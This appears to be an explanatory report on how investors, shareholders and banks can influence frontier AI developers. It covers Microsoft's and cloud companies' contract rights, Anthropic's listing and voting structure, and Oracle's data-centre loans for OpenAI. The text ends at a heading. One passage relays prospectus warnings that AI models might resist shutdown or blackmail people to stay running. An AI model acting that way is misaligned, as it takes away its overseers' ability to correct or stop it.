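Before October 2025, OpenAI's board alone could declare that the company had reached AGI, and such a declaration could end Microsoft's access to later models, according to TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance*. This gave the nonprofit contractual leverage over its largest investor. The October agreement required an independent panel of experts to verify any such declaration, which protected Microsoft from one made for commercial reasons but weakened the board's leverage.

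In February 2026, Microsoft and OpenAI said that the process for deciding whether OpenAI had reached AGI was unchanged. In April they agreed that OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison (2026) and the research firm Directions on Microsoft (2026) took this to mean that the AGI clause was gone. But the April announcement does not mention the panel, so the panel may still have its other power under the October terms, which was to end Microsoft's access to OpenAI's confidential research methods.

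Microsoft would now have less leverage over OpenAI's computing than it did in 2023, because OpenAI has other suppliers, including Oracle. By spring 2026 OpenAI also planned to buy 2 gigawatts of capacity on Amazon's chips, and Amazon planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI. Microsoft hinted that it might dispute the Amazon deal but took no legal action. But Microsoft kept its licence, so it could again offer OpenAI's staff a place to continue their work.

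### Rights that cloud companies hold in AI developers

The FTC staff also examined Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic, using company documents up to September 2024. They redacted many details to protect trade secrets, and often did not say which partnership included a particular right. Their findings still show how much influence a cloud company can gain beyond what its shares provide.

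- **Consultation.** At least one agreement let the cloud company's executives advise the developer, and at least one gave the cloud company advance notice of important decisions. Microsoft had an observer on OpenAI's board for some months after the 2023 crisis.
- **Information.** Cloud companies received confidential financial data and details of how developers built their models. One followed its partner's weekly revenue, and at least one partnership let employees work inside the other company.
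- **Exclusivity.** Some agreements favoured the cloud company over its rivals. At least one effectively stopped the developer from releasing a model on its own service before launching it on the partner's cloud.
- **Required spending.** Anthropic had committed to spend at least $4 billion with Amazon, which had invested $8 billion in it, and at least $3 billion with Google, which had invested $2.55 billion.

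The report gives no example of a cloud company using any of these rights to demand a safety test or delay a dangerous model. This is weak evidence that none did, because the staff were studying competition and removed a lot from the published version. The closest any company came to using these rights for safety was in July 2024, when Microsoft gave up its observer seat and a spokesperson said that regular meetings with OpenAI would continue and would "ensure stronger collaboration across safety and security".

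The October 2025 agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI contained some language about safety. Microsoft's rights to models made after AGI came "with appropriate safety guardrails", which the announcement did not define. OpenAI could release open-weight models, which anyone can download, if they met "requisite capability criteria", which are unpublished and may serve Microsoft's commercial interests. Still, the clause shows that an investor's contract can restrict which models a developer releases.

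Some existing rights could serve safety with little change. A cloud company that is entitled to receive a new model no later than the public could ask for the results of outside tests when it receives the model. Advance notice of major decisions would give it time to object. Required spending is much less promising because it penalises a developer for pausing.

### The competition regulators' objection

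FTC staff worried that these partnerships could make it hard for developers to change cloud providers and leave other developers short of chips. They also worried that cloud companies could use their partners' secrets to build competing models. One company in the study had an internal document describing the risk of a partner "cloning" its research. Giving Microsoft, Amazon or Google a wider right to inspect models for safety would also give them more to copy.

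Stronger rights, such as a veto over OpenAI's releases, would also give the British regulator better grounds for finding that Microsoft's influence had become de facto control and for reviewing the partnership as a merger. Microsoft gave up its observer seat while regulators were examining the partnership, which suggests that competition law can discourage investors from keeping even a modest monitoring role.

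The FTC staff did not accuse any of the companies of breaking the law in their report. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2025) thinks the report's significance is uncertain because the Trump administration has different priorities. Weaker enforcement would reduce the legal risk of giving investors stronger rights in the United States, but it would not remove the conflict of interest.

An independent test, of the kind a cloud contract could require, would avoid much of this difficulty. If a model failed the test, the investor could delay the next payment without holding a general veto. OpenAI has postponed its stock market listing and still raises money privately. In February 2026, SoftBank announced another $30 billion investment in three equal instalments, and it paid the second on 1 July, according to SoftBank's *Execution of Follow-on Investment (Second Tranche) in OpenAI* (2026). An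 investor could attach a safety condition to instalments like these.

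## Shareholders: Anthropic's listing and votes at the listed technology companies

SoftBank paid OpenAI in instalments and could set a condition for each one. Someone who buys shares on a stock exchange pays the whole price at once, usually to another shareholder rather than the company, and so has no later payment to withhold. Public shareholders receive information, can vote at company meetings and can sell their shares. Anthropic's listing in November 2026 gave them a lot of information about a frontier developer but almost no power over it.

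### The terms of the sale

Anthropic filed its prospectus, the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on 26 October, and its shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November. The Tech Portal reports that strong demand let it increase the number of shares on offer from 825 million to about 980 million and charge $83 for each, above its planned range of $70 to $78. The sale raised $81.3 billion, in addition to the $26 billion from suppliers. About 956 million of the shares were new, so nearly all of the money went to Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. The shares opened at $111.50 and later fell to around $99, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026).

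At $83 a share, the company was worth about $1.1 trillion, not counting staff options and similar rights. The public offering covered only about 7% of its shares. Most earlier investors must wait up to 180 days to sell the bulk of their holdings, and the founders and other large holders up to a year.

Investors had their best chance to impose a safety condition before 19 November, while Anthropic itself was selling the shares. Even then, one fund's refusal to buy would have achieved little, because other buyers wanted more shares than Anthropic had first planned to sell.

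### What Anthropic had to disclose

A company that sells shares to the American public must tell buyers what could damage their investment, and buyers can sue if the prospectus is misleading. Lawyers therefore tend to list every risk they can think of. Even so, Anthropic's list was unusually long, filling 93 of the prospectus's 335 pages. SpaceX's list filled 38 of more than 250 pages, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*.

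Anthropic warns of catastrophic risks to humanity and describes how they might arise. Models might resist being shut down, or blackmail people to stay in operation. As Claude does more of the work on its successors, it could pass on flaws that are hard to detect, and new models might arrive faster than Anthropic can evaluate them. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* adds that the company may be unable to buy enough insurance, because a catastrophe could exceed the entire insurance industry's capacity.

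NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that Anthropic warns in its prospectus that the large cloud companies could favour their own AI models in pricing or in access to computing capacity. Google and Amazon supply Anthropic with computing, own shares in it and resell Claude. Most of Anthropic's computing costs are fixed, while its revenue depends on how much customers use its models, so slow growth could leave it short of cash and in default on its financing.

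This is useful to anyone trying to influence the company, but securities law requires it to disclose risks to its shares, not to the public. Boston 25 News quotes Anthropic's warning that fast progress could lead to safety incidents, regulation or damage to its reputation, all of which "could adversely affect our business". Securities law does not oblige Anthropic to reduce the risks it describes. A clear warning may even protect the company, because shareholders who lose money would find it hard to claim they were misled.

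Now that Anthropic is listed, it must report its finances every quarter and publish an annual report. OpenAI is still private and has no such duty.

### Slowing down, but only together

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to improve the capabilities of its best models more slowly. He also promised to give outside evaluators permanent access to Anthropic, much like an employee's. After a close reading of the prospectus, the newsletter thezvi concludes that Anthropic will give evaluators this access on its own but will slow down only if the rest of the industry does too. Anthropic also told investors that it would lose to its rivals if it did not use AI to speed up its own research. Yeni Safak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that the company acknowledged its safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors".

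On the day of the listing, Amodei sounded bolder. He promised that Anthropic would pace the training and deployment of its systems, "taking as long as is necessary" to be confident that they were safe, and would not bend to business or political pressure. The two positions are compatible if he meant that Anthropic would hold back an unsafe model but would not otherwise slow its research unilaterally. But they conflict in the most important case, when making a model safe takes so long that a rival gets ahead.

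Investors don't seem to have punished Anthropic for Amodei's call to slow down. Yeni Safak reports that the company's expected value fell from $2 trillion in mid-August to about $1.5 trillion in late October, but links this to slower growth and collapsing prices for AI services. The Tech Portal reports that $2 trillion was still under discussion in early October, some weeks after the call. Buyers then paid more than the planned price.

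They may have trusted Anthropic to make money at a slower pace, or they may not have expected anyone to slow down. The second explanation seems more likely to me only if one takes seriously Amodei's own statement that the more ambitious kinds of global agreement were unlikely.

### Why outside shareholders cannot win a vote

Anthropic has five classes of shares, which Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, and Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, describe:

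| Class | Main holders | Ordinary votes | Other rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders, other investors | 49.9% in total | A share of the profits |
| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% | None |
| T (one share) | Long-Term Benefit Trust | None | Elects and removes most of the directors |
| N | Google, Amazon, Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | None, unless the law requires them | A share of the profits; becomes Class A if sold to an unaffiliated buyer |
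| E | Employees other than the founders | None | Votes on certain protections |

Suppose a fraction *s* of the Class A votes supports a proposal that the founders oppose. Its total support is

49.9% × *s*

Even if every Class A share votes in favour, so that *s* is 1, the proposal loses by 49.9% to 50.1%. The founders also own Class A shares, and The Korea Times puts their combined stake at about 10% of the company. If they cast 10% of the Class A votes, outsiders can reach at most 0.9 × 49.9%, or 44.9%, of the total vote. The real ceiling may be lower, because Google's and Amazon's shares count towards the size of the company but not towards the vote, so a 10% stake in the company would carry more than 10% of the Class A votes.

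Selling more Class A shares doesn't change the result, since the whole class shares the same 49.9% of the votes. It also wouldn't help if Amazon sold its stake to a fund that cared about safety, because the fund would gain votes only at the expense of other Class A holders.

Each founder has one vote on how to use the Class F share, so any four of the seven can decide, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out. If the founders reach no majority, the share follows the split among Class A votes, and the public in effect decides. This could happen only if a founder abstained or left, since seven yes-or-no votes always produce a majority. The Class F share disappears once the number of remaining founders has been below three for 90 days.

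Investors have accepted such terms before, and often profited. Jay Ritter, a finance professor whose data Lichtenberg cites, found that technology companies that listed with more than one class of share since 1980 beat comparable shares by about 19 percentage points over three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. This helps explain why few funds refuse to invest, though it doesn't prove that founders' control causes good returns.

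The founders' majority also protects Anthropic from shareholders who want it to take more risks. If Amodei delayed a profitable model for six months, investors who objected could not vote him out. Whether that makes Anthropic safer depends on the founders and on the one body that can overrule them.

### How strong is the trust?

The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of Anthropic's seven directors. Its trustees have no financial interest in the company and choose their own successors. They include Ben Bernanke, a former head of the US central bank, and Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank. According to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, the trust has no say in strategy or daily management and cannot itself dismiss Amodei. It would have to appoint directors willing to dismiss him.

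The trust's majority on the board has also been less secure than it looks. In early October, one of its four seats had been empty since May, which left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders. The shareholders' three included Amodei and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) found that the company's charter at the time let the chief executive break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest. Amodei could not have broken a tie over his own removal, but he could have broken one over releasing a model. The trust could have prevented this by filling the empty seat.

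Outsiders have long worried that somebody could abolish the trust. AI Lab Watch, a project that follows the safety practices of AI companies, complained that shareholders could apparently overrule or change it, on terms Anthropic had not published. In June, Fortune (2026) reported that a large majority of investors could end the trust. In the October charter, loops found nothing that let shareholders override the trust without its consent, and inferred that any such power must be in the trust's own agreement, which was still unpublished.

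After reading the prospectus, thezvi concluded that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If so, Anthropic has given a formal vote to much the same coalition that defeated OpenAI's board in 2023. If directors dismissed Amodei over safety, his co-founders and staff might have the right to reverse the decision, without anyone threatening to resign. But employees worried about safety could also refuse to support the founders.

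When the founders' share lapses, the directors will serve staggered three-year terms, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. Public shareholders could then win ordinary votes, but the trust would still choose most of the board, and shareholders could replace the other directors only gradually.

Shareholders have one route that does not depend on votes, which is to sue. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and Delaware law lets holders of $2 million of a listed company's shares sue directors who fail to weigh its public purpose. That is about 24,000 shares at the listing price. But courts rarely second-guess directors who have no personal stake in a decision, so a suit would be more likely to expose documents than to stop a training run.

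### OpenAI waits

Altman called going public in 2026 "ill-advised", and OpenAI postponed its listing until 2027. Yeni Safak reports that the company wanted to see how the market received Anthropic's listing. The delay lets OpenAI avoid the scrutiny of a prospectus for another year but does not commit it to developing models more slowly.

A listing could also give OpenAI a reason to seek changes to the promises it made to Delaware and California, including its safety committee's right to halt a release. One critic told Fortune he would not be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to modify the agreement should the company's structure make it hard to sell shares at a good price. The attorneys general could refuse, and Anthropic's sale gives them a good argument, since investors paid over $80 billion for shares that carried very little control.

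### Proposals at the big technology companies

Shareholders of listed American companies can put proposals to a vote at the annual meeting. Most proposals are advisory, so a board may ignore even one that passes. Shareholders have mainly used proposals on AI to request reports.

In 2024, the investment firm Arjuna Capital asked Meta and Alphabet to report on the risk of their AI tools spreading false information. Each proposal got roughly a sixth of the votes. This result understates support among outside investors, because Meta's founder, Mark Zuckerberg, held about 61% of the company's votes and Alphabet's two founders held just over half of theirs. If the founders voted against the proposals and all other shareholders voted, about 43% of the other votes at Meta and about a third at Alphabet were in favour. These are rough estimates, and the true shares were probably higher, since some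 small shareholders never vote.

Microsoft and Amazon have one vote per share, so no founder could block a proposal alone. At Microsoft, a December 2024 proposal requesting a report on how the company obtains its training data got around 36% of the vote. At Amazon, a trade union federation's proposal earlier that year for a board committee on AI got about 10%. Equal voting rights do not guarantee that a proposal will pass, since its supporters would also have to persuade the big fund managers that hold much of both companies.

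These votes are hard to link to any change in conduct. Microsoft published its first annual report on responsible AI in May 2024, five months after about a fifth of its shareholders' votes backed a request by Arjuna, but it had already promised the White House such a report.

Meta's record on child safety suggests that shareholders can spot a problem early and still be ignored. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, Meta for years resisted activists who raised the subject at its meetings, then agreed in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns over it. Zuckerberg could outvote the activists, but all of Meta's shareholders bear the cost of the payment.

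Norway's sovereign wealth fund is one of the largest investors that might support such proposals. It favours one vote per share and publishes how it will vote five days before a meeting, which gives other investors time to follow. In 2023 it also published its expectations of companies that develop or use AI, including that their boards understand the technology and are accountable for its risks. The fund typically owns about 1.5% of a large listed company. If it bought that proportion of Anthropic's Class A shares, it would have 0.75% of the ordinary votes, so its public reasons for voting might have more influence than the votes themselves.

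### Who can say no?

Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, argue that everyone who builds, funds, regulates or deploys frontier AI should answer three questions in public:

1. Who inside the organisation can stop a system, and who answers for letting it go ahead?
2. Who outside checks the decision, and what can they do if they disagree?
3. What happens when AI builds AI faster than anyone can check it?

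An answer counts only if it includes a named person, a date, a number that others can measure, and a stop that somebody has used or tested. A developer that has never stopped anything should admit it. The questions are addressed to funders as well as developers, and "an investment fund in Oslo" is mentioned as one possible recipient. Such a fund could put them to the companies it owns.

Investors can learn from Anthropic's prospectus who appoints the directors and that two of them, Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, sit on a safety and risk committee. They cannot tell from those facts who could halt a training run over Amodei's objection. OpenAI's safety committee comes closer to having that power, but it does not have to publish its decisions.

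On the second question, Anthropic's evaluators will be able to look closely and give warnings. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that outsiders cannot stop anything at most laboratories. Anthropic's trust has more power because it can replace directors, but replacing them is a slow way to stop an imminent release.

Anthropic acknowledges the danger that prompts the third question but does not commit to an answer. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that developers publish how long it takes to build a system and how long it takes to check it. Investors could track both figures each quarter, as they do revenue. If building time fell from six months to two while checking still took three, anyone could see that checking had fallen behind, even without access to the model.

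The proposal suits weak shareholders fairly well because it calls for publication and does not require a developer to slow down, so the founders could agree to it without giving up much. Almost all of the fifty older safeguards studied for the proposal, such as referees and second signatures, began as a single rule that one party adopted without waiting for the others. But nothing obliges a developer to go first. At Anthropic, a resolution demanding answers would fail if the founders opposed it, even if every other shareholder voted in favour.

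Funds that track an index cannot credibly threaten to sell either. Anthropic could qualify for the Nasdaq-100 after 15 trading days, and if it joins, funds that track the index will have to buy its shares however it responds to shareholders. An active fund such as Norway's has more freedom to sell, but selling would only pass its votes to a buyer who may care less.

The three questions have a better chance at Microsoft and Amazon, where investors could win a majority without a founder's consent. Shareholders there could also ask who decides whether to keep serving a customer such as Anthropic after a serious incident.

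## Banks and the Oracle data centres for OpenAI

Unlike public shareholders, who pay once, banks decide again with every new loan. In late 2025 and 2026, banks became reluctant to increase their lending tied to Oracle, the software and cloud company that supplies much of OpenAI's computing. Some refused to fund sites that Oracle would lease, and others tried to sell loans they had already made. They were worried about repayment, not about OpenAI's models. Oracle lost one site to Microsoft and now pays far more to borrow, but most of the construction has gone ahead.

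### Who borrows and who repays

Oracle's contract with OpenAI is worth $300 billion, and Oracle leaves much of the borrowing for the buildings to other companies. A builder such as Crusoe or Vantage borrows from banks, through a special purpose vehicle, to pay for construction. Oracle then leases the building, fills it with chips and sells the computing to OpenAI. The banks therefore depend on Oracle's rent, and Oracle depends on OpenAI's payments.

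A few large banks arrange each loan. They commit the whole sum, collect a fee, and plan to sell most of the debt to other banks and investors, a process called syndication. Selling the debt frees them to lend for the next site. The loans are meant to be short-term, and the builder would normally replace them with longer-term debt once the building is finished and earning rent.

| Site | Builder | Borrowed | What happened |
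|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas (original site) | Crusoe | About $10bn | Nearly complete in November 2026 |
| Abilene (expansion) | Crusoe | Not disclosed | Lenders balked at Oracle; Microsoft took the lease |
| Shackelford County, Texas, and Port Washington, Wisconsin | Vantage | $38bn | Banks took months to sell the loans |
| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | Stack Infrastructure | About $18bn | Sale stalled; some lenders sold at a loss |
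| Michigan | Related Digital | Not disclosed | Some banks stayed out; the builder turned to bonds |

JPMorgan Chase and the Japanese bank MUFG led the effort to sell the $38 billion of loans for the data centres in Texas and Wisconsin. Exame's *Grandes bancos buscam repassar risco de dívidas bilionárias ligadas a data centers* (2026), which relays the Financial Times, reports that this took more than six months. Some banks offered the loans at a discount to buyers outside banking. Vantage, however, says the banks had largely sold the loans by the end of 2025 and that all of them sold as much as they needed to. In both accounts, the banks eventually found buyers, but while they waited, the arranging banks had less room to finance other projects tied to Oracle and OpenAI.

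The clearest refusal was at Abilene, where, according to Hindustan Times, lenders were unwilling to finance an expansion of the campus with Oracle as the tenant, so Crusoe leased it to Microsoft. In Michigan, Related Digital chose Bank of America to lead the financing partly because it had less Oracle-related lending than other banks.

### How a limit on one borrower works

Banks limit how much they lend to any one company, so that a single default cannot ruin them. The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and supervisors, sets the international standard, which caps a bank's exposure to one borrower, or to a group of connected borrowers, at 25% of its Tier 1 capital. This capital is mostly shareholders' money and absorbs losses first. A vehicle that gets nearly all its income from Oracle would ordinarily count as connected to Oracle. Banks also set their own, lower limits. The Decoder's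 *Building AI data centers is becoming a stress test for banks* reports that the data-centre loans were reaching these internal limits.

The banks have not published their limits, so this example uses invented ones. Suppose a bank has $80 billion of Tier 1 capital, which makes its Basel cap $20 billion. The bank's own limit for a company with Oracle's credit rating is 5% of capital, or $4 billion, and it has already lent Oracle $1 billion directly. It now commits $8 billion to a construction loan, planning to keep $1 billion and sell $7 billion.

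- On signing, its exposure to Oracle is $9 billion, or 11.25% of capital. This is within the Basel cap but more than twice its own limit, which it exceeds for a while because it expects to sell.
- If it sells the full $7 billion, its exposure falls to $2 billion, and it can lend another $2 billion for the next Oracle site.
- If it sells only $3 billion, it is left with $6 billion. It is then $2 billion over its limit and must turn down the next Oracle site, however good the interest rate.

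The buyers have limits too. A smaller bank with $8 billion of capital and the same 5% rule could hold $400 million of Oracle exposure. The first bank would need ten such buyers, each with no existing Oracle exposure, to sell the remaining $4 billion.

The example also explains what happened at Abilene. When Microsoft replaced Oracle as tenant, the loan counted against each bank's Microsoft limit instead of its Oracle limit, and the Microsoft limit presumably had more room. Microsoft is also much less likely than Oracle to default. The change of tenant solved the banks' problem without reducing the size of the data centre.

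### New Mexico loans at a discount

Banks had more trouble selling their loans for the New Mexico campus, called Project Jupiter. About 20 banks lent $18 billion for it in late 2025. In September 2026, Reuters relayed a Financial Times report that banks in the group, including Santander and Jefferies, were quoting the loans at 89 to 91 cents on the dollar. Sales to other investors had stalled because of Oracle's growing debts, and the banks were holding more of the loans than they had planned.

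If those prices applied to the whole $18 billion, the lenders would have had paper losses of between $1.6 billion and $2 billion. The discount also makes new loans more expensive. An investor who buys at 90 cents on the dollar and is repaid in full two years later earns roughly 5.5% a year on top of the loan's interest, and so has little reason to fund another Oracle site for a lower return.

Later that month, news emerged that Oracle had sent the builder a force majeure notice, which can excuse a party from its contractual obligations when events are outside its control. Oracle wanted protection from paying rent if the opening planned for 2028 was delayed. It said that it was not leaving the project, according to Free Press Journal's *Oracle Invokes Force Majeure On Massive New Mexico AI Data Center Project*. The notice was still bad news for the banks, because the rent was supposed to repay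 them.

Shortly after the notice, HSBC sold about $300 million of the loan at a price in the mid-80s, according to The Straits Times' *HSBC offloads US$300m in troubled data centre loan at steep discount*. At 85 cents on the dollar, the loss would be about $45 million before fees. Banks usually hold construction loans until the building is finished, and an agreement among the lenders can prevent them from selling earlier.

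The Dutch bank ING reportedly put a dozen data-centre loans worth about $500 million up for auction in November. Only $25 million of that was for New Mexico. *A Wall Street Mystery Seller Is Now Trying to Dump $500 Million* (Ehsan, 2026) points out that nobody has called the loans impaired, and that a bank might sell simply to reduce its exposure to one industry.

Other banks keep the loans but pay investors to cover some of the losses if borrowers default, an arrangement called a synthetic risk transfer. JPMorgan and Citigroup were looking for such investors in late November, according to EconoTimes' *JPMorgan, Citi Seek Investors for AI Loan Credit-Risk Transfers* (2026). These deals are harder to arrange for data centres than for ordinary company loans, because repayment depends on a few tenants and on buildings that do not exist yet.

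Nadig, in *AI Risk Is 'Moving Somewhere Harder to See'*, relays a Semafor report that some banks were shedding risk to make room for more AI lending, and that some selling happens every December anyway. So the banks' moves to shed risk do not mean they are abandoning AI. Crosman (2026), in *How banks are navigating the AI data center backlash*, lists JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citi, Morgan Stanley, Wells Fargo and Bank of America among the biggest backers of data centres. She found that local opposition was changing how banks managed risk but was not slowing them down.

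### What Oracle pays now

S&P, a credit rating agency, lowered Oracle's rating to BBB-, one step above junk, in July 2026. According to *Oracle-Aktie nach Rating-Klatsche im Minus*, S&P did so because it expected Oracle to invest $90 billion to $95 billion in its 2027 financial year, up from an earlier estimate of $60 billion, and its cash flow to fall $42 billion short of its spending. OpenAI also accounted for about half of Oracle's $638 billion of contracted future sales.

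Another downgrade would make Oracle's bonds junk, which many funds are not allowed to hold. S&P has said it could downgrade Oracle again if the company's debt stays above 4.5 times its yearly earnings before interest, tax and similar charges. S&P's analyst expected the ratio to peak at 4.4, according to CNA's *Oracle Corp goes for high-stakes ratings gamble in AI strategy* (2026). The ratio is below 1 at Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta.

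Oracle has changed its plans with its credit rating in mind. In October it promised to raise no more than $20 billion from the markets through its 2030 financial year, excluding refinancing of old debt, and it raised that amount in early November. According to EconoTimes' *Oracle Says It Has Funding Secured for OpenAI Infrastructure Contract* (2026), half came from new shares and half from bonds paying 7% to 8.65%. Oracle plans to reduce the cash it needs up front through credit from suppliers, advance payments from customers and chips that customers provide.

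So creditors influenced what a major OpenAI supplier did. They had a published number, a regular measurement and a penalty that Oracle could not avoid by changing banks. Safety conditions on computing, such as Musk's conditions for Anthropic, have had none of these. But because the number measured debt, Oracle could keep it from worsening by asking others to pay for the same data centres.

The market has also singled Oracle out. *Oracle Anleihe* (2026) compares how much more interest investors demanded, relative to a safer bond, than three months earlier:

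| Borrowers | Increase over three months, percentage points |
|---|---|
| CoreWeave | 5.57 |
| Oracle | 1.78 |
| Data-centre projects | 1.18 |
| Chipmakers | 0.30 |
| Large cloud companies | 0.18 |

An extra 1.78 percentage points of interest on $10 billion of bonds costs Oracle $178 million a year. Oracle spent $28.5 billion on data centres and other investments in a single quarter, so the extra interest on one bond issue will not stop it from building. The higher cost of its financing as a whole is more serious, because Oracle has far more than $10 billion of debt to refinance and has had to sell new shares after its share price fell steeply.

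On 20 November Oracle said it had "secured all the funding we need to fulfill our contract with OpenAI". The statement covers Oracle's own side of the contract, including credit from suppliers. It does not show that the banks have sold their New Mexico loans or that OpenAI will be able to pay for the computing.

Investors became worried again on 4 December, when the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had missed an internal fourth-quarter revenue target by nearly 20%. Oracle's shares fell 7.8% that day, and the cost of insuring its debt reached a record, according to CNA's *Oracle's five-year CDS widens to new peak, bond yield hits record high*. Insuring $10 million of Oracle debt for five years now costs about $385,000 a year. On the common assumption that lenders would lose 60% of their money in a default, this price implies about a 6% chance of default each year. The real chance is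 probably lower, because insurers want a profit and because banks that cannot sell their Oracle loans have driven up the price by buying this insurance.

### Evidence of delay

Financing trouble has slowed the projects less than the headlines suggest. Oracle said in April that every data centre it was developing for OpenAI was on time. In November it said that Abilene, where OpenAI trained its GPT-6 Astra model, was nearly complete and that the Shackelford County campus had all its permits. The first of Nvidia's newest server racks were due there within weeks, according to CNA's *Oracle says OpenAI infrastructure deal is fully funded after final capital raise*. Oracle is reporting on its own schedule, but a finished data centre is hard to fake, and OpenAI has clearly been using Abilene.

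The evidence of delay is strongest in New Mexico, where a campus designed for 2.45 gigawatts has had to wait for air and pipeline permits. The permits seem to be the main cause of the delay. Oracle called the project "definitely on track" on 10 September, but news of the force majeure notice followed within weeks, so its assurances deserve some caution. Still, the banks had already committed the money for construction, so their difficulty in selling the loans hurts them more than it hurts the builder, at least until the builder needs another loan.

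Microsoft took over the Abilene expansion. The transfer must have taken some time, but there is no public estimate of how long. OpenAI lost capacity it might have had from Oracle when the whole industry was short of computing. Since Microsoft also supplies OpenAI, some of that capacity could in principle still serve OpenAI's models.

Sites that were never proposed are harder to count, because a builder who knows that banks have little room for more Oracle loans may not design another Oracle campus. But lenders did not restrict credit to AI as a whole. *Oracle Anleihe* puts AI-related debt issued in 2026 at more than $500 billion. The large cloud companies alone raised $279 billion, over two and a half times their total for 2025, so a builder could look for a tenant among them instead.

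### What bank supervisors could do

The banks in this case refused on their own initiative. Supervisors such as the US Federal Reserve and the European Central Bank could make them refuse more often, in three main ways.

Bank regulators could tighten exposure limits. A lower cap on loans tied to Oracle would mostly repeat what happened at Abilene, where Crusoe leased the site to Microsoft after lenders balked at Oracle as the tenant. A stronger rule would cap the total a bank can lend to projects that depend on one AI developer. If OpenAI's payments support data centres leased by Oracle and by three other companies, a bank would count its loans for all four against a single OpenAI limit. Changing the tenant would not avoid the limit as long as OpenAI remained the final customer. But banks would have to know who uses each building and how much of the rent that customer's payments cover.

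Bank regulators could also raise capital charges, the amount of shareholders' money that a bank must hold against a loan. The Basel standard gives a typical project loan a risk weight of 130% during construction. If a bank must hold capital worth 10% of its weighted loans, a $1 billion construction loan requires $130 million of capital. At a weight of 250%, it would require $250 million. If shareholders expect a 12% return and the bank can borrow at 5%, the extra $120 million of capital would cost the bank $8.4 million a year, or 0.84% of the loan. Oracle is still building even though investors have added more than twice that much to its borrowing costs in three months.

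Stress tests might have more effect, because they could reveal a shared weakness that reviews of individual loans would miss. A supervisor could ask each large bank how much it would lose if OpenAI stopped paying its suppliers for a year. A good test would include the funds and insurers that have taken on some of the risk, since some of them borrow from banks. In the United States, the Federal Reserve's stress test normally helps determine how much capital a bank must hold, so a bad result would be costly.

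All three measures apply to banks, but AI companies can borrow elsewhere. In 2013, US regulators discouraged banks from making very large loans to companies that were already deeply in debt. *Macroprudential Policy and the Revolving Door of Risk* (Kim, Plosser and Santos) found that the most closely supervised banks cut back on these loans, while lenders outside banking made more of them and then borrowed more from banks. Data-centre builders already have alternatives to bank loans. Related Digital turned to bonds in Michigan when it saw the trouble with bank loans, and suppliers can guarantee private loans, as Broadcom has done for Anthropic's chips.

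The lenders also answer to different governments. The banks named in these deals are American, Japanese, Spanish, British and Dutch. If one country adopted a stricter rule, banks from the others would take a larger share of the business, so supervisors would need to act together.

### Official warnings in 2025 and 2026

Central banks became more worried about AI lending as debt replaced companies' own cash. In October 2025 the chief economist of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas, compared the AI boom to the internet boom of the late 1990s. He thought a crash would probably not cause a wider financial crisis, because companies were not paying for the boom with debt.

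That reassurance was soon out of date. In December 2025 the Bank of England cited estimates that spending on AI infrastructure could exceed $5 trillion over five years, with about half coming from outside the technology companies, mostly as debt. The Bank warned that, if so, a fall in AI share prices could also cause losses on loans. In January 2026 the IMF estimated that even a moderate fall in the value of AI companies, combined with tighter credit, could reduce world growth by about 0.4 percentage points.

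The March 2026 BIS note that described data-centre leases as "shadow borrowing" focuses on how a shock might spread: a vehicle might be unable to renew its loans, private lenders might all pull back at once, or a technology company might have to honour its guarantees. The views in the note are those of individual economists, not of the Bank for International Settlements as a whole.

These warnings concern repayment and share prices, not what an AI model might do, and they did not come with a ban on lending to Oracle. Exposure limits affected Oracle's data centres in 2026 far more than anything a central bank said about AI.

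### Safe loans and safe models

Bank supervisors want banks to survive if an AI company fails. A safety regulator wants the company to avoid building something dangerous, and may want it to pause even if it is thriving. These aims differ and can conflict. Google is a very safe borrower whether or not it tests its models well. A developer that delays a profitable model for six months becomes a worse credit risk, because it may struggle to pay for computing it has already ordered, so a bank that looked only at repayment would prefer that it release the model.

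When Microsoft replaced Oracle on the Abilene lease, financial stability probably improved, because the banks got a stronger tenant and spread their risk, but AI safety did not. The site would still hold a data centre for frontier-scale computing, and none of its users had promised to do any testing.

A bank that did care about safety would also find it hard to impose a safety condition. Its contract is with the builder's special-purpose company, which leases the data centre to Oracle, and Oracle sells computing to OpenAI. The bank would have to persuade the builder to put the condition in the lease, and Oracle to put it in its contract with OpenAI. It could do this only before signing its own contract, when the builder might still go to another bank. Bank supervisors have authority over the soundness of banks, and setting rules for training AI models would stretch that authority.

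A law could make AI safety a factor in lending decisions. Investors already react to the prospect of regulation. After the Democrats' sweeping win in the US midterm elections, fear of tougher rules helped wipe $3 trillion off the value of large American companies, according to Reuters' *ING puts $500 million of data-center loans up for sale*. If a government could suspend a developer's large training runs after a failed safety test, lenders would want to know the test results before they financed its next data centre. They would also have a reason to lobby against the law, because every suspension would put repayment of their loans at risk.

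## The $35 billion loan for Anthropic's chips

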